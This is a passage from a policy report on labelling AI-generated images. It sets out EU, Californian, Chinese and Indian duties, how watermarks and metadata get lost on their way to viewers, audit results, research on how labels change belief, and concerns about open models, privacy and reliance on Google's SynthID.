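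Chinese platforms also have to check uploads. If the metadata identifies a picture as generated, the platform labels it as generated. If only the user says so, the platform labels it as possibly generated. If neither does but the platform finds other signs of AI, it labels the picture as suspected to be generated. Viewers can therefore learn more about the strength of the evidence than they could from a single "AI" label.

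India's amended rules for online services took effect on 20 February 2026. Services that let people create synthetic pictures must label them prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or a similar mark with a unique identifier. Large social platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, use technical means to check the answer, and label the picture if it is synthetic. The government had proposed that labels cover at least 10% of the picture, but dropped this from the final rules.

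| Duty | Who has it | Applies from | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: machine-readable mark and detector | Providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU: visible disclosure of deepfakes | Deployers | 2 August 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California: latent disclosure, option of a manifest one, free detector | Generators with over a million monthly users | 2 August 2026 | $5,000 per violation, each day counted separately |
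| California: find provenance data, show it and keep it | Large platforms | 1 January 2027 | $5,000 per violation, each day counted separately |
| California: option to mark real photographs | Camera and phone makers | 1 January 2028 | $5,000 per violation, each day counted separately |
| China: visible label and metadata; checks on uploads | Generators and platforms | 1 September 2025 | Set by other Chinese laws |
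| India: visible label and embedded mark; checks on uploads | Generators and large platforms | 20 February 2026 | Possible loss of legal protection for users' content |

In December 2026, every duty in the table applies except California's rules for platforms and cameras.

### How a mark gets lost on the way to the viewer

Suppose someone asks Gemini for a realistic picture of a flood in a real city and posts it on a social platform. Google has added a SynthID watermark and C2PA metadata, and the user has switched off the visible sparkle. The table shows the picture's path to another user's screen.

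| Stage | Metadata | Watermark | Who has to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini delivers the file | Present | Present | Google has to mark it in the EU and California |
| The user takes a screenshot | Lost | Usually survives | A private user has no duty under Article 50 |
| The platform processes the upload | Missing already, or removed now | Usually survives, but needs a detector | Platforms in China and India must check; California follows in 2027 |
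| Another user sees the post | Not visible unless the platform shows it | Not visible | An EU deployer has to label a deepfake, but this user is not one |

If the user uploads the original file instead of a screenshot, the platform can read the metadata before removing it and add its own label. Some platforms discard the metadata without adding a label. The EU's code encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve the metadata, but does not require them to.

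A platform would need a separate arrangement with Google to scan millions of uploads for SynthID, because the public portal does not allow bulk checks. Even then, the platform might put the label in a menu or a description that few people open.

Losses at each stage add up. As an invented example, suppose 60 of 100 marked pictures reach a platform with their metadata, the platform labels 70% of those, and viewers notice half of the labels. Viewers would learn the origin of only 21 pictures, although 95 of the 100 might still have a readable watermark. In a case like this, a company could truthfully report a very robust watermark while most viewers learn nothing from it.

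### What audits of platforms found

In the larger of two notable audits published in 2025, Indicator posted 516 generated images and videos on several large platforms, including Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled about 30% of them. Indicator chose the generators and platforms, so the posts weren't a random sample and the result can't be used to estimate what share of all generated posts goes unlabelled. It is still strong evidence that labelling was unreliable, because many of the posts came from tools whose makers mark their output.

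In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms. The video carried Content Credentials, a standard metadata record of its origin. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and they had to open the description to see this. One video is not enough to estimate a failure rate, and platforms may handle pictures differently. But an unreadable file is unlikely to explain the missing labels, since the video had this standard record when the newspaper uploaded it.

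Both audits predate the main duties in the EU and California, so they cannot show whether the new laws have improved labelling. A new audit should test three kinds of upload: original files, copies with the watermark but no metadata, and unmarked pictures from a model that anyone can run. Comparing the results would show whether a platform checks metadata, watermarks or the picture itself. It should also include real photographs, to catch platforms that wrongly label them as AI-generated.

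### Do labels change what people believe?

Labels usually make people somewhat more sceptical, even when the labelled material is true. *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (Wittenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey experiments with 7,579 people in total. Labels that described how the content was made and labels that warned it could mislead both reduced belief in the accompanying claims. Labels that only identified the content as AI-generated had little effect on how likely people said they were to engage with it. A plain "AI" label may therefore do more to change beliefs than to stop a picture from spreading, although people's survey answers may not match what they do online.

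*Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff et al., 2025) tested labels on pictures with more than 1,300 people in the US and the EU. Labeling a picture as generated made false claims beside it less credible, as intended, but it also made true claims less credible, so people were partly treating "generated" as if it meant "false". In experiments with nearly 5,000 people, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that an "AI-generated" label also made text headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false, though the effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label.

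Unlabelled pictures can also gain undeserved trust. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that, when some pictures had labels, participants considered false claims more credible if they came with an unlabelled, human-made picture. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found a similar *implied truth effect* with fact-checkers' warnings, where marking some false headlines made the unmarked false ones seem more accurate. A genuine photograph with a false caption may therefore become more persuasive once platforms start to label generated pictures.

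How much trust an unlabelled picture deserves depends on what share of generated pictures the platform labels. Suppose 20 of every 100 pictures in a feed are generated, and the platform labels 30% of them and no real ones. Of the 94 unlabelled pictures, 14 are generated, or about 15%, so a missing label is only weak evidence that a picture is real. If the platform labelled 90%, only 2 of the 82 unlabelled pictures would be generated, and viewers would have good reason to trust them. Better labelling therefore makes each remaining miss more convincing, which is a reason to tell people that coverage is incomplete. Labelling is still worth improving, because far fewer generated pictures would go unlabelled.

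### The burden on open models

Marking is harder for developers who publish a model's weights, since they don't control how other people run it. A small developer may also earn nothing from the model and have no servers to run a detector on. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover Article 50, so a provider who offers an open-source generator in the EU still has to mark its output.

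The code lets developers use another company's marks and detector, though they remain responsible for the result. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use of an expensive detector. The code also encourages model developers to build the watermark into the model, which would help companies that build products on that model. For open-source releases, a warning in the documentation not to remove metadata marks is enough.

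WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video evidence, wanted the code to be stricter about open-weight models. Its concern is reasonable, since people who want to deceive can choose an unmarked model. But a stricter rule for new releases would not affect models people have already downloaded, and it could burden honest developers more than the people it is meant to stop.

From January 2027, California's act will bar "hosting platforms" from knowingly offering a generator that does not add the required disclosures. According to the National Law Review, these platforms include sites that let Californians download a generator's source code or weights. This rule is easier to enforce than one for every developer, but someone could still get such a generator from a site elsewhere.

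### What a mark could reveal about its user

A watermark's payload could identify the user. It takes 33 bits, about a quarter of SynthID-O's payload, to give every person on Earth a different number. Nothing Google has published suggests that its watermark identifies users, but the company has not explained the payload. A unique number for each picture, which California requires where feasible, could also identify the user if the company recorded which account made the picture.

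A dissident who uses a generator to mock a government could be in danger if the company had to hand over its records. WITNESS criticised the second draft of the EU's code for not addressing privacy in its rules on signed metadata, and considered general data protection law too vague to be enough there. The final code encourages companies to leave privacy-sensitive details out of the additional metadata, and says that any they do include must comply with data protection law. This is an improvement, but it still relies partly on the law that WITNESS found too vague. Companies could reassure users more by publishing what each field of the payload contains.

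### Relying on Google's watermark

Massin names OpenAI, Apple and Nvidia among Google's partners on SynthID. A shared watermark makes checking simpler, and smaller developers do not have to invent their own.

The main risk is that a reliable way to remove or forge SynthID could make the watermarks of many companies, including OpenAI and Google, unreliable at once. Google, which competes with its partners, also controls the public portal, including its threshold and usage limits. C2PA metadata provides some protection because it follows an open standard, but many pictures lose their metadata.

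The code lets companies use different watermarks. They can connect their detectors through a standard interface, or add a *signpost*, a public mark that identifies which detector to use. They can also run a shared detector if any other signatory can join. Google's portal could become one if it were open to companies that use other watermarks. A signpost would probably reduce dependence on Google more than a shared detector, because each company could keep its own system, but it would also have to survive editing.

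### Labels on lightly edited photographs

Photographers objected in 2024 when Meta put the same "Made with AI" label on real photographs with small edits as on invented scenes. Meta changed the wording to "AI info", and later moved the label into a menu for pictures that had been edited with AI but not generated by it. Moving it was fairer to photographers, but also made the label easier to miss on photographs edited to deceive.

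The AI Act includes an exception meant to avoid the problem. Providers need not mark the output of tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the input (Paul, Weiss, *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*). When the European Commission (2026) announced its guidelines, it gave correcting spelling and grammar as an example of standard editing. Edits to photographs are harder to classify, because the size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Removing a weapon from someone's hand may change less than 1% of the pixels, while brightening the whole picture changes every pixel and usually misleads nobody.

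The better solution is to record what the edit did. The code encourages companies to put the type of edit, such as "object removal", in the metadata, and lets detectors show which parts of a picture AI has changed. A viewer could then see that someone had only removed a street sign from a photograph of a real flood. A platform cannot show this if it labels pictures from the watermark alone.
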